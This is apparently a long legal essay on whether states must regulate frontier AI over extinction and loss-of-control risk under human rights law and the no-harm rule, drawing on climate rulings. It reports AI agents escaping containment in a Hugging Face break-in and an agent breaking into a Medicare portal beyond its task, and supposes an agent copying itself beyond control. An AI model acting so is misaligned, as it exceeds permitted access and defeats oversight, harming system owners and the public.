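Druzin and colleagues begin with a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. But their footnotes cite two different surveys, one of researchers who work on language and another by the group AI Impacts. The first figure also covers catastrophes short of extinction, since many people could survive a nuclear war.

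AI Impacts ran a larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and it was the same when the question was limited to the next hundred years. The survey asked others for the probability of the same outcome as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

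A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 2,000 each year. British safety regulators have treated one in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industrial hazard should normally impose on a member of the public. The researchers' median estimate is five times that limit. The comparison is rough, because disempowerment need not kill anyone, but it shows that a danger with a probability of only 5% can still be real in the legal sense. It is harder to say whether anyone has good grounds for the 5% estimate.

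Evidence about AI systems themselves is newer. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and some thirty governments backed, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The incident was far from an extinction event, but it was an actual containment failure that investigators could examine, whereas nobody has ever observed a collider produce a black hole.

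Druzin and colleagues list two heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, among those who have expressed concern about existential risk. Company heads have an interest in making their technology sound powerful, but few industries advertise by warning that their products could be deadly. Governments can't easily claim ignorance, because António Guterres told world leaders at Davos in January 2024 that the "runaway development" of AI was an existential threat, and Türk asked for red lines in September 2026.

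### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' best argument, which is compatible with AI becoming very capable, is that human extinction is extremely hard to cause. People live on every continent and on remote islands, and killing most of them would not cause extinction. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, and found each immensely difficult. An AI system would need, among other things, to pursue extinction as an objective and to keep operating without human maintenance.

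The survey figures are also weak evidence. No species has been destroyed by its own machines, so the probability cannot be calculated from past cases, and no accepted theory supplies one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates are therefore too unreliable to guide policy. The 2023 answers partly support their view. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI might end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a higher median than those asked about all the ways. Researchers who understand how to train a model may have no special knowledge of how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

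A sceptic would add that incidents like the one at Hugging Face can make people safer, because investigators study them, developers repair the weaknesses, and governments learn what to require. On this view, there will probably be many failures from which humans recover, and courts should deal with the failures that occur.

This is a good argument against confident forecasts and against calling extinction imminent, but a weaker one against a duty to investigate. RAND did not rule extinction out, and if an estimate is too unreliable to justify regulation, it can't show that regulation is unnecessary either. Learning from failures is possible only if the early ones are survivable. They may well be, but that is part of what governments would need to find out.

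### Which tests AI meets

The risk from AI easily meets the test of plausible indications. Many qualified researchers have described how loss of control could happen, some of the behaviour they feared has appeared in practice, and even sceptical analysts do not rule out human extinction. If a state already owes a duty of care over AI, it must not ignore this evidence.

The most important test for the United States is the reasonably foreseeable test, because the country is a party to the Covenant but not to the European Convention. A reasonable government in late 2026 can foresee that highly capable AI systems might escape their developers' control and cause deaths. Whether it can foresee extinction is more doubtful, but it hardly needs to separate the two, since extinction would begin with the loss of control that it should already be guarding against. The test is therefore probably met for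 loss of control, and arguably for extinction. *Billy* suggests, however, that it would be hard to hold a government in breach if it were taking serious protective measures.

The evidence does not yet show a real and immediate risk of extinction. The threat may be serious, but it is not ascertainable in the way that the danger from methane under a rubbish tip was, and nobody has shown that any existing system could kill everyone. Firm evidence that a developer was training such a system would change this, but it might come when very little time was left to act. That possibility is a reason to doubt whether the "real and immediate risk" test, which was devised in a case about a violent schoolteacher, suits this kind of danger, but courts have not replaced it.

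The collider case gives weak support to governments that want to dismiss the risk from AI. The warnings about black holes came from a few people whose premises most physicists had ruled out, and cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions countless times without disaster. No majority of experts has ruled out the danger from AI, and there is no comparable natural evidence that it is safe. The German judges' standard would therefore favour precautions, because experts discuss a comprehensible way for the disaster to happen and cannot completely exclude it. To rely on the result of that case, a government would need a safety analysis of AI that most of the relevant scientists accept, as CERN had for the collider.

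## People abroad, future generations and humanity as a whole

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and about 17% in China, the two countries whose companies build most frontier AI. Nearly four in five people live elsewhere. Under human rights treaties, a state owes duties only to people within its "jurisdiction", which normally means people on its territory. Jurisdiction can also extend to people abroad (extraterritorial jurisdiction), but courts disagree about when it does.

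### When a state owes duties to people abroad

Suppose a company in California is training a model that it might lose control of, and a farmer in Kenya asks whether the US government owes her any protection. The older cases would not help her, because courts found that a state had jurisdiction over people abroad mainly where its army controlled the area or its agents held or attacked them. No American official has that kind of power over her.

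The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted a wider test in 2017, in advisory opinion OC-23/17, after Colombia asked about protecting the Caribbean Sea. If an activity in one state causes environmental damage that violates the rights of people in another, those people fall under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage began, provided that state has effective control over the activity. The court reasoned that this state is in a position to prevent the harm. It also included potential victims, which matters when the harm has not happened yet. Under this test the farmer has a fairly good case, because the US government can regulate a laboratory in California.

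Druzin and colleagues overstate the case when they write that this principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life that begins on a state's territory, including AI. The judges called jurisdiction abroad exceptional, said that courts should interpret it restrictively, and based their test on rules about cross-border environmental damage. Their reasoning about control suits AI well, but applying it to AI would be a new step. The United States has also never ratified the American Convention, which the opinion interprets. The judges repeated the test in *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), on the climate emergency, and said that all members of the Organization of American States, which include the United States, should consider that opinion. But an advisory opinion cannot bind the United States to a treaty it has not joined.

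The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the test in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children, most of them living outside Argentina, had complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Argentina and four other states. The Committee added a requirement that the state could have foreseen the harm. It also treated Argentina's ability to regulate emitters as effective control over the emissions. That reasoning helps extend the duty to AI, because private companies do most AI development too. The Committee dismissed the complaint only because the children had not gone to the Argentine courts first.

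*Sacchi* may matter most for China, which has not ratified the Covenant but ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1992. Article 6 of that convention recognises every child's inherent right to life, and China's reservation to the article is about family planning. An advocate can therefore rely on the convention against China, at least on behalf of children. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the convention.

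Under the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36, a state owes duties to people outside its territory if its activities, or those of companies based in its territory, affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The Committee applied a version of this impact test in *A.S. v. Italy*, which concerned a shipwreck in October 2013. A boat carrying several hundred people was sinking in the part of the Mediterranean where Malta was responsible for rescues. Passengers phoned the rescue centre in Rome, and an Italian navy ship was nearby, but Italy was slow to act and more than 200 people died. The Committee decided that those who died had been within Italy's jurisdiction, partly because Italy's decisions affected them directly and foreseeably. It also relied on the phone calls and the position of the navy ship, which had made the passengers dependent on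 Italy in particular.

The Kenyan farmer has no such connection with the United States. It would be harder to show that the government's failure to regulate affected her directly than that the effect was foreseeable, because the actions of an escaped AI system would come between that failure and her death. One could respond that the failure would allow those actions to happen, but the Committee has never decided a case like that.

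The European Court of Human Rights took a much narrower approach in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people living in Portugal complained that the 33 states were doing too little about climate change. The court accepted much of their argument, including that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory and that climate change is "truly existential" for humankind, but it held that only Portugal had jurisdiction. To have jurisdiction over someone abroad, a state must control the person, not just things that affect the person's interests. Otherwise, the court said, states would owe duties to people "practically anywhere in the world".

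The judges said that the gravity of an issue does not extend jurisdiction, which weakens the argument that the size of the threat from AI is enough to establish it. Part of their reasoning applies less well to AI, however. They stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming and transport and cannot generally be traced to particular installations, and they left open how to treat more localised harm across a border. Companies train frontier models in a fairly small number of data centres, which a government can find and inspect. But the possible victims are everywhere, so the worry about a duty without limits remains.

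Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) criticises the decision for leaving a gap in protection. The judges denied there was a gap, because every state must still answer to its own people for its own share of the problem. This reasoning makes sense for climate change, to which every state contributes, but is less convincing for AI, since Kenya can reduce its own emissions but has no frontier laboratory to regulate. The decision does not bind the United States or China, but it would make it very difficult for anyone living abroad to pursue a similar claim against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based.

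### The American position and the people at home

Article 2 of the Covenant requires each state to ensure the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States takes "and" literally, so a person must meet both conditions. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States in the negotiations, proposed adding the reference to territory so that her government would not have to legislate for occupied Germany, Austria and Japan.

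The State Department told the Human Rights Committee in 1995 that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights did not apply outside American territory. The International Court of Justice rejected a purely territorial reading in 2004, in its advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, concluded in 2010 that the American reading was not the best one, but the government repeated its 1995 position in 2014. Most of this dispute has been about what soldiers and other officials do abroad. A failure to regulate a Californian company would happen on American soil, but the American reading would still exclude people abroad, because it depends on where the individual is.

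Extinction would also kill the 340 million people in the United States, so whether the country has a duty to regulate does not depend on whether it owes duties to people abroad. Including people abroad can affect how much it must do, because the measures must be in proportion to the lives they protect.

Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and reduce the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. It would prevent 80,000 expected deaths worldwide, at a cost of $1.25 million each. Only 3,400 of those deaths would be in the United States, which comes to about $29 million each if the government counts no one else. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the rule is worth its cost if the government counts everyone alive, but not if it counts only people in the United States. If the rule reduced the probability by one in 10,000 instead, it would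 be worth its cost even on the narrower count, so whether a government counts people abroad matters most for expensive measures that reduce the risk only slightly.

Whether states owe duties to people abroad also matters for disasters that fall short of extinction. An escaped AI system might shut down power grids in countries with weak computer security but do little damage in the United States. A government that considered only its own people would have less reason to guard against this.

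The farmer also cannot invoke a duty that the US government owes to Americans, even though she would benefit if the government performed it. Kenya might have its own claim under the separate rules on harm between states.

### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Lawyers disagree about whether people who are not yet born can have rights, or whether governments only have duties concerning them. Germany's constitutional court took the second view in a 2021 climate decision. It held that the state's duty of protection extends to future generations, but that people who do not yet exist have no fundamental rights, so nobody can claim this duty as a personal right.

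The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of experts adopted in February 2023, treat future generations as holders of human rights, arguing that no human rights treaty limits its protection to people living now. Governments were more cautious when they adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. The declaration refers to the "needs and interests" of future generations, and Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reports that legal experts wanted stronger language about rights. The Pact for the Future, which governments adopted at the same time, acknowledges "rising catastrophic and existential risks". None of these texts is binding, and the governments' choice of "interests" suggests that they have not accepted that unborn people hold rights.

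Courts increasingly mention future generations. Foster writes in *Due Regard for Future Generations* that the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 climate opinion, said fairness between generations requires "due regard" for the interests of later ones. Foster suggests that this may include a procedural duty to analyse those interests. Under such a duty, a government deciding whether to license a training run would have to consider what extinction would mean for future generations, though it could still grant the licence.

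The Inter-American Court's 2025 opinion goes further than any of these. The judges recognised a right to a healthy climate. They said the collective form of this right protects the interests of present and future generations and belongs "indivisibly" to the groups that share those interests. Opinio Juris' *Not Only Humans, Not Only the Present* (2025) traces the underlying idea to the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss and quotes the judges' description of humanity as a "moral and legal community that endures over time". If the community holds the right, nobody has to identify the unborn people who will benefit from it.

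It is hard to say whose rights extinction would violate by preventing future births. A person born in 2150 into a ruined climate can reasonably complain about what governments did in 2026, but if humanity ends in 2050, nobody will be born in 2150. The Maastricht Principles do not solve this problem, because they define future generations as those that "will exist" and deny that embryos or fetuses have a right to be born. The idea of humanity as a lasting community works better, because that community exists now and extinction would destroy it. But the judges developed that idea for the climate, and no treaty gives humanity a general right to continue.

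An advocate can usually avoid the question of whether unborn people have rights by relying on the rights of children. Most victims of an extinction in the next few decades would be people already alive, many of them now young. In *Sacchi*, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child said that states have heightened obligations to protect children from foreseeable harm. Children are ordinary rights-holders, so their claims do not depend on a theory about the unborn, although those claims do not cover everything that would be lost.

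### A peremptory ban on irreversible harm

In the same 2025 opinion, the judges declared that a peremptory rule, which no treaty can override, prohibits massive and irreversible damage to the environment. This claim would be very powerful if it applied to AI.

They inferred this rule from existing peremptory rules rather than from treaties or what states do. They reasoned that people need a habitable planet to enjoy any right, including those that peremptory rules already protect. If international law allowed conduct that irreversibly destroyed the conditions for life, those rules would become pointless. Because the principle of effectiveness requires judges to interpret legal rules so that they achieve their purpose, they concluded that the ban on destroying the conditions for life must be peremptory too.

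The Inter-American Court's argument for a peremptory rule protecting the climate is easy to adapt to AI, since people must be alive to enjoy their rights. If the argument is sound for the climate, it is probably at least as sound for extinction. But it is doubtful even for the climate. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a rule is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises it as one, and the judges relied on deduction instead. Verfassungsblog (2026) calls this the opinion's "most legally audacious" step with regard to sources of law. The International Law Commission's non-exhaustive 2022 list of peremptory rules includes the bans on genocide, slavery and torture but nothing on the environment. The judges were also divided on some of the opinion's most ambitious points, as I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court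 of Human Rights* notes.

The argument is also too broad. People need food and peace to enjoy their rights, but that does not mean every policy that endangers the food supply breaks a peremptory rule. The judges limited their conclusion to massive and irreversible damage, but that limit does not come from the principle of effectiveness.

Even if the ban exists, AI development may not breach it. The judges were concerned with conduct that causes such damage to the environment, and they relied on a large body of climate science to show that it does. Training a model creates a disputed risk and may cause no harm. An AI system that killed everyone with an engineered virus might also leave forests and oceans in better condition than before, so a ban on environmental damage would not obviously cover it.

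### Whether extinction is worse than eight billion deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that only the war that kills everyone would end human history, which might otherwise have continued for a very long time. Human rights law does not make this distinction. Courts find violations of the right to life for particular people and have no separate category for the loss of humanity.

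An international court came closest to this question in 1996, when the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It said that these weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". Yet it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that conclusion, which was adopted on the president's casting vote. If the law clearly placed the survival of humanity above that of any one state, the answer should have been easier, at least for uses that threatened everyone.

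International law treats the destruction of some groups as a distinct wrong. In 1946 the UN General Assembly described genocide as denying "the right of existence of entire human groups", and compared it with homicide, which denies an individual's right to live. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, genocide means killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". The number of deaths does not determine whether killings are genocide. Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide when they killed more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, whereas a government that kills far more of its political opponents may not have. If destroying one people is worse than the murders involved, the same is presumably true of destroying all peoples.

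The convention also requires states to prevent genocide, and the International Court of Justice explained this duty in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). It held that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it. The duty to act begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, which depend on how much it can influence the people likely to commit the crime. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army with money and weapons and had close ties with its leaders, but did nothing to prevent the genocide. A state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded.

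A duty like this would suit extinction well. It has no territorial limit, so the Kenyan farmer's location would not matter. It would also bind states without frontier developers, such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML supplies the machines that make the most advanced chips. A government could not excuse itself by saying that restraint by one country would achieve nothing while others raced ahead. However, the Court held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. That rule would need to change, because a duty that could be breached only once humanity was extinct would be useless.

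The existing duty to prevent genocide does not cover accidental extinction, because genocide requires intent. A company that loses control of a model does not intend to destroy any group, and the Genocide Convention deals with crimes by persons, so the AI system's goals do not count. Humanity is also not one of the protected groups. Extinction would destroy every nation and religion, but nobody would have chosen the victims for belonging to one.

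Even deliberate extinction fits the definition of genocide badly. Suppose the members of a cult used AI to design a virus that killed everyone. They would not have targeted people for belonging to a particular group, such as Kurds or Catholics, so a prosecutor might do better with extermination, a crime against humanity that does not require an intent to destroy such a group. Extermination still requires a knowing attack on a civilian population, so it would not cover a laboratory that was merely careless.

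## The duty to prevent harm to other states

Under customary international law, every state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. This duty of prevention, also called the no-harm rule, binds the United States and China regardless of which human rights treaties they have ratified. Kenya may therefore have a claim against the United States that the Kenyan farmer does not, because the United States would owe the duty to Kenya as a state, and Kenya would not need to show that the farmer was within American jurisdiction. Precaution matters here only as part of that reasonable care, so its disputed status as an independent rule is less of a problem than it is for Druzin and colleagues. The main difficulty is that most of the cases on the duty are about pollution.

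### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

A smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to make sure that the smelter stopped causing damage, even though it was privately owned. But the tribunal limited the rule to serious injuries established by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard that a state could not have met if it only feared a future disaster.

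In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania had watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and that it had failed to warn the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, but the Court accepted circumstantial evidence because a victim can rarely investigate inside another country.

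*Pulp Mills* (2010) was about what a state must do before any harm occurs. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The International Court of Justice said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. A state has not exercised due diligence if it does not assess the possible cross-border effects of a risky industrial project. Argentina could not prove that the mill in operation had polluted the river, but Uruguay had still broken its treaty duty to notify Argentina before approving the mills.

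### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set out general rules for lawful but dangerous activities. They are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023), and they had not led to a treaty by 2015 (United Nations, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, 2015). Courts nevertheless use them as a guide to customary law.

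Article 2 matters most for extinction because it defines a risk of significant harm to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The International Law Commission explains that whether the articles apply depends on both the probability of an accident and the size of its effects. They cover both a factory that will probably spoil a neighbouring state's fishing and a nuclear reactor that will almost certainly never melt down. They do not cover an activity with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous.

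An advocate therefore doesn't have to show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Article 2 deals with low probabilities, but experts disagree about what the probability is. The Commission addresses this problem with an objective test, based on what a properly informed observer would have understood about the possible harm at the time. Loss of control over AI probably passes this test, for the same reasons that it is probably a reasonably foreseeable threat under the right to life.

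An activity can also become dangerous after it begins. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake weakens. Similarly, AI training that threatened nobody in 2019 might be dangerous in 2026. A state has a continuing duty to find out which activities on its territory now carry such a risk.

A state must authorise any activity covered by the articles, including one already under way when it adopted them. It must base the decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and give them up to six months to respond before it decides. Those countries have no veto, and the state may withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets. For a frontier training run, almost every country would be entitled to notification, but the most useful technical details would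 probably stay secret.

States must make the effort expected of "a good Government", and the greater the hazard, the more effort they must make. The oldest authority the International Law Commission cites for this is the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that British shipyards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States asked for diligence in proportion to "the magnitude of the subject", and the tribunal largely agreed. It also criticised Britain for relying on the limits of its own law, because a state must amend laws that are insufficient. By that reasoning, the United States could not excuse a failure to regulate frontier AI by saying that Congress had given no agency power over it.

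### The climate opinion of July 2025

In its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (23 July 2025), the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to a danger that every state faces. The judges unanimously rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, like the fumes from the Trail smelter. In one respect AI fits the older cases better than climate change does, because an escaped system would come from one developer in one country, whereas greenhouse gases come from everywhere.

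The duty can arise before any harm occurs, and states must consider the possible long-term effects of present activities. They need laws, procedures and enforcement that cover private companies. Even non-binding standards help determine how much a state must do, so voluntary AI safety standards could gradually raise the legal minimum. The Court also expects more of states with greater resources.

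Some of the Court's findings would apply to AI much more easily than others.

| Finding | What the Court relied on | Whether it helps with AI |
|---|---|---|
| States must seek the science they need to assess a danger | General due diligence | Yes, if the duty covers AI |
| Uncertainty does not justify delay | Rio Declaration and the 2011 seabed opinion | Yes, if the duty covers AI |
| The standard of care is "stringent" | Scientific consensus on the climate | Only if another reason supports it |
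| States must work towards specific targets | The temperature goal of the Paris Agreement | No, since states have agreed no goal |
| Obeying the treaties suggests that a state is meeting its customary duties | The climate treaties | No, since no comparable treaty exists |
| A state can be responsible without causing harm | General rules on state responsibility | Yes, though the point is less settled for a purely future danger |
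| Human activity has caused significant harm | Scientific consensus on the climate | No, an AI claim would need its own evidence |

The Court called the standard "stringent" because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established". It relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treated as the best available science. Advocates of AI regulation will probably want to borrow the word, but the nearest equivalent for AI, the International AI Safety Report, records wide disagreement about loss of control. The Court also said that the required effort increases with the seriousness of the possible harm, which is another way to reach a demanding standard. No harm is more serious than extinction, but the Court did not explain how far the seriousness of a harm can make up for a disputed probability.

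The duty to seek scientific information is more useful, since it matters most when scientists disagree. The International Court of Justice also agreed with the 2011 seabed opinion that precaution is part of due diligence. But it added that precaution guides states "where applicable", which leaves some room for argument.

The Court found a separate customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. States must make good-faith efforts to agree on collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. The Court based this duty partly on the UN Charter, which calls for cooperation on international problems of every kind, but described it only in environmental terms. If the duty extends to AI, the United States and China would have to negotiate seriously about the risk of losing control of AI.

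Some governments objected that private companies produce the emissions. The Court answered that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate those companies. It added that a state can be responsible whether or not its wrongful act causes harm. Causation matters when another state claims reparation, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. This makes the duty to prevent harm much more useful against extinction risk than the duty to prevent genocide, which a state breaches only if genocide takes place. A sceptic could reply that the climate had already suffered harm by 2025, so the judges did not have to decide whether a state breaches the duty by failing to regulate a danger that has never hurt anyone.

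### Whether the duty covers software

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of economic and social policy, such as a rise in interest rates that causes unemployment in a neighbouring state. It also said that the harm must result from the physical nature of the activity. In its example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

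Loss of control is more like the accidental explosion than the war, because nobody has to decide to cause harm. A terrorist who used a model to design a virus would be closer to the war. But an AI system is dangerous because of what its software can do, which a strict reader would not call a physical quality like the chemistry of explosives. The articles therefore cover frontier AI only on a generous reading. This matters less for the customary duty, because the Commission adopted the limit to keep its project manageable and did not claim that states have no duties beyond it.

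A government could also object that the modern duty protects only the environment, which is how the Court described it in 2010 and 2025. The best answer is *Corfu Channel*, where the victims were ships and sailors. When the Court summarised the states' arguments in 2025, it mentioned that it had derived the environmental duty from a general no-harm principle, citing *Corfu Channel*. The Commission's articles also cover harm to people and property.

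*Corfu Channel* required Albania to warn ships about a minefield that it knew was there. It did not require anyone to license an activity or assess its risks in advance. Those stricter duties come from environmental law, so an advocate who relies on *Corfu Channel* to show that the duty to prevent harm covers AI would still need to explain why they also apply. The best explanation is that reasonable care includes these steps when an activity is very dangerous, but no international court has said this about AI.

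The objection about cyberspace is harder to answer because it rests on governments' own statements. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. This is almost the rule in *Corfu Channel*, yet the experts called it a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since published position papers that treat due diligence in cyberspace as a legal duty. Israel and New Zealand have doubted that it is one, and the United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule. The United States has not accepted a binding duty either.

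Even supporters of a duty to prevent harm to other states mostly have a narrow one in mind. It typically begins when a state learns of a particular operation and can stop it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial but influential guide to the law on cyber operations, rejects a general duty to take preventive measures. The narrower duty would do little to make a government supervise AI training before something went wrong.

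But the reasons for caution are weaker for frontier AI. A state that had to prevent all hacking from its territory might need to monitor everyone's internet traffic, whereas there are few frontier developers and governments know who they are. The British doubt was also about a *specific* rule for cyberspace. If a general duty of prevention already exists, one could argue that a government must show why computers are an exception. Courts have not settled who has to prove what, and the American position would make the argument hard to win against the United States.

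### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution, then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password.

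Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that an OpenAI agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email the next day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

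If Australia claimed that the United States had violated its duty of prevention, it would first have to address what the American government knew. Information Age's timeline records no American official learning of the breach before OpenAI emailed Australia, and a private company's knowledge does not count as the government's. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges could infer that Albania knew because it had been watching the strait. Australia would need similar evidence that American officials had been watching this agent.

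The Commission's test is easier to meet, because it concerns what a government should have known about the activity in general. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. A well-informed government therefore knew by June 2026 that AI agents could break into computer systems. It was less obvious that an agent would do so when its task was to look up medical spending.

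Reasonable care would probably have included rules for containing agents that lack the usual safeguards, and a requirement to report quickly when one enters somebody else's system. American federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach. With a reporting rule, Australia would have learned of it about four weeks earlier, the time between OpenAI's internal record and its email. To find the breach earlier, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its agents while they were running.

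Australia would probably still lose, because the harm seems too small. The Commission requires harm to be more than "detectable" and to have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file, but that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted data. Further evidence could change this, since Hollingworth reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Australia could also argue that the duty is about risk, and that an agent able to enter a statistics portal might enter a hospital's network next time. That is its best argument, but it supports a demand for better supervision more than a claim for compensation.

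If there were a small chance that the agent would copy itself onto servers around the world, become impossible to stop and eventually kill everyone, the harm would clearly be significant, and the low probability would be enough under Article 2. The duty would also require much greater care. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and by then it could be far too late to regain control of such an agent. The United States would have to make sure that developers monitored their agents during training and internal use, because this one caused trouble without being a public product.

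The main dispute would then be whether the danger was foreseeable. The American government knows from the Medicare breach and the break-in at Hugging Face that agents can enter other people's systems without being told to. It could still argue that a properly informed observer would not infer a danger of extinction from a hacked statistics portal. This defence would be fairly strong if American officials had examined frontier systems and found that they lacked the abilities needed to cause extinction. It would be much weaker if they had never looked, because they have a continuing duty to identify dangerous activities.

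## What a state would have to do

No court has said what a state would have to do if it owed a duty to protect people from frontier AI, whether under the right to life or the duty of prevention. The climate cases offer the most detailed guidance, because climate change also endangers everyone and comes largely from private businesses, and no government can stop it alone.

### What the Swiss case required

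In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, which had complained that heatwaves were harming its members and that Switzerland was doing too little to cut emissions. The Court set out what climate regulation must contain. A state should set a date for carbon neutrality, quantify the emissions it will allow until then, and adopt intermediate targets. It should be able to show whether it is meeting its targets, update them using the best available evidence, and act in good time. The Court judges the framework as a whole, so a single shortcoming is not necessarily a violation. The public must also be able to see the conclusions of the relevant studies and have its views considered.

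Switzerland had aimed to cut its emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020 but cut them by about 11%. Voters rejected a new law in a June 2021 referendum, and in early 2024 the country still had no statutory targets for 2025 to 2030. A newer act promised that the government would propose concrete measures "in good time", but the Court did not accept that promise as a substitute for regulation, or the referendum as an excuse.

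The Court gave Switzerland a lot of freedom over the means of its climate policy but little over the aim, because the science was clear and states had already committed themselves to carbon neutrality. Governments have made no such commitment about AI, so judges would probably leave them more room to decide how much risk to accept. Verfassungsblog's *The ECtHRs KlimaSeniorinnen Judgment* describes even the Swiss ruling as mainly procedural. On that reading, a state needs a rigorous framework, but the Court does not dictate how ambitious it must be beyond reaching net neutrality around mid-century.

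The demand for numbers is the hardest part to apply to AI. States measure emissions in tonnes, and scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount will cause, but extinction risk has no such unit. Switzerland argued that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget. The Court was unconvinced, partly because Germany's constitutional court had already rejected the same argument. A government would have much better grounds for making this argument about AI. It could still set limits on things that evaluators can test, such as a model's ability to copy itself or break into computers, and require stronger safeguards above those limits.

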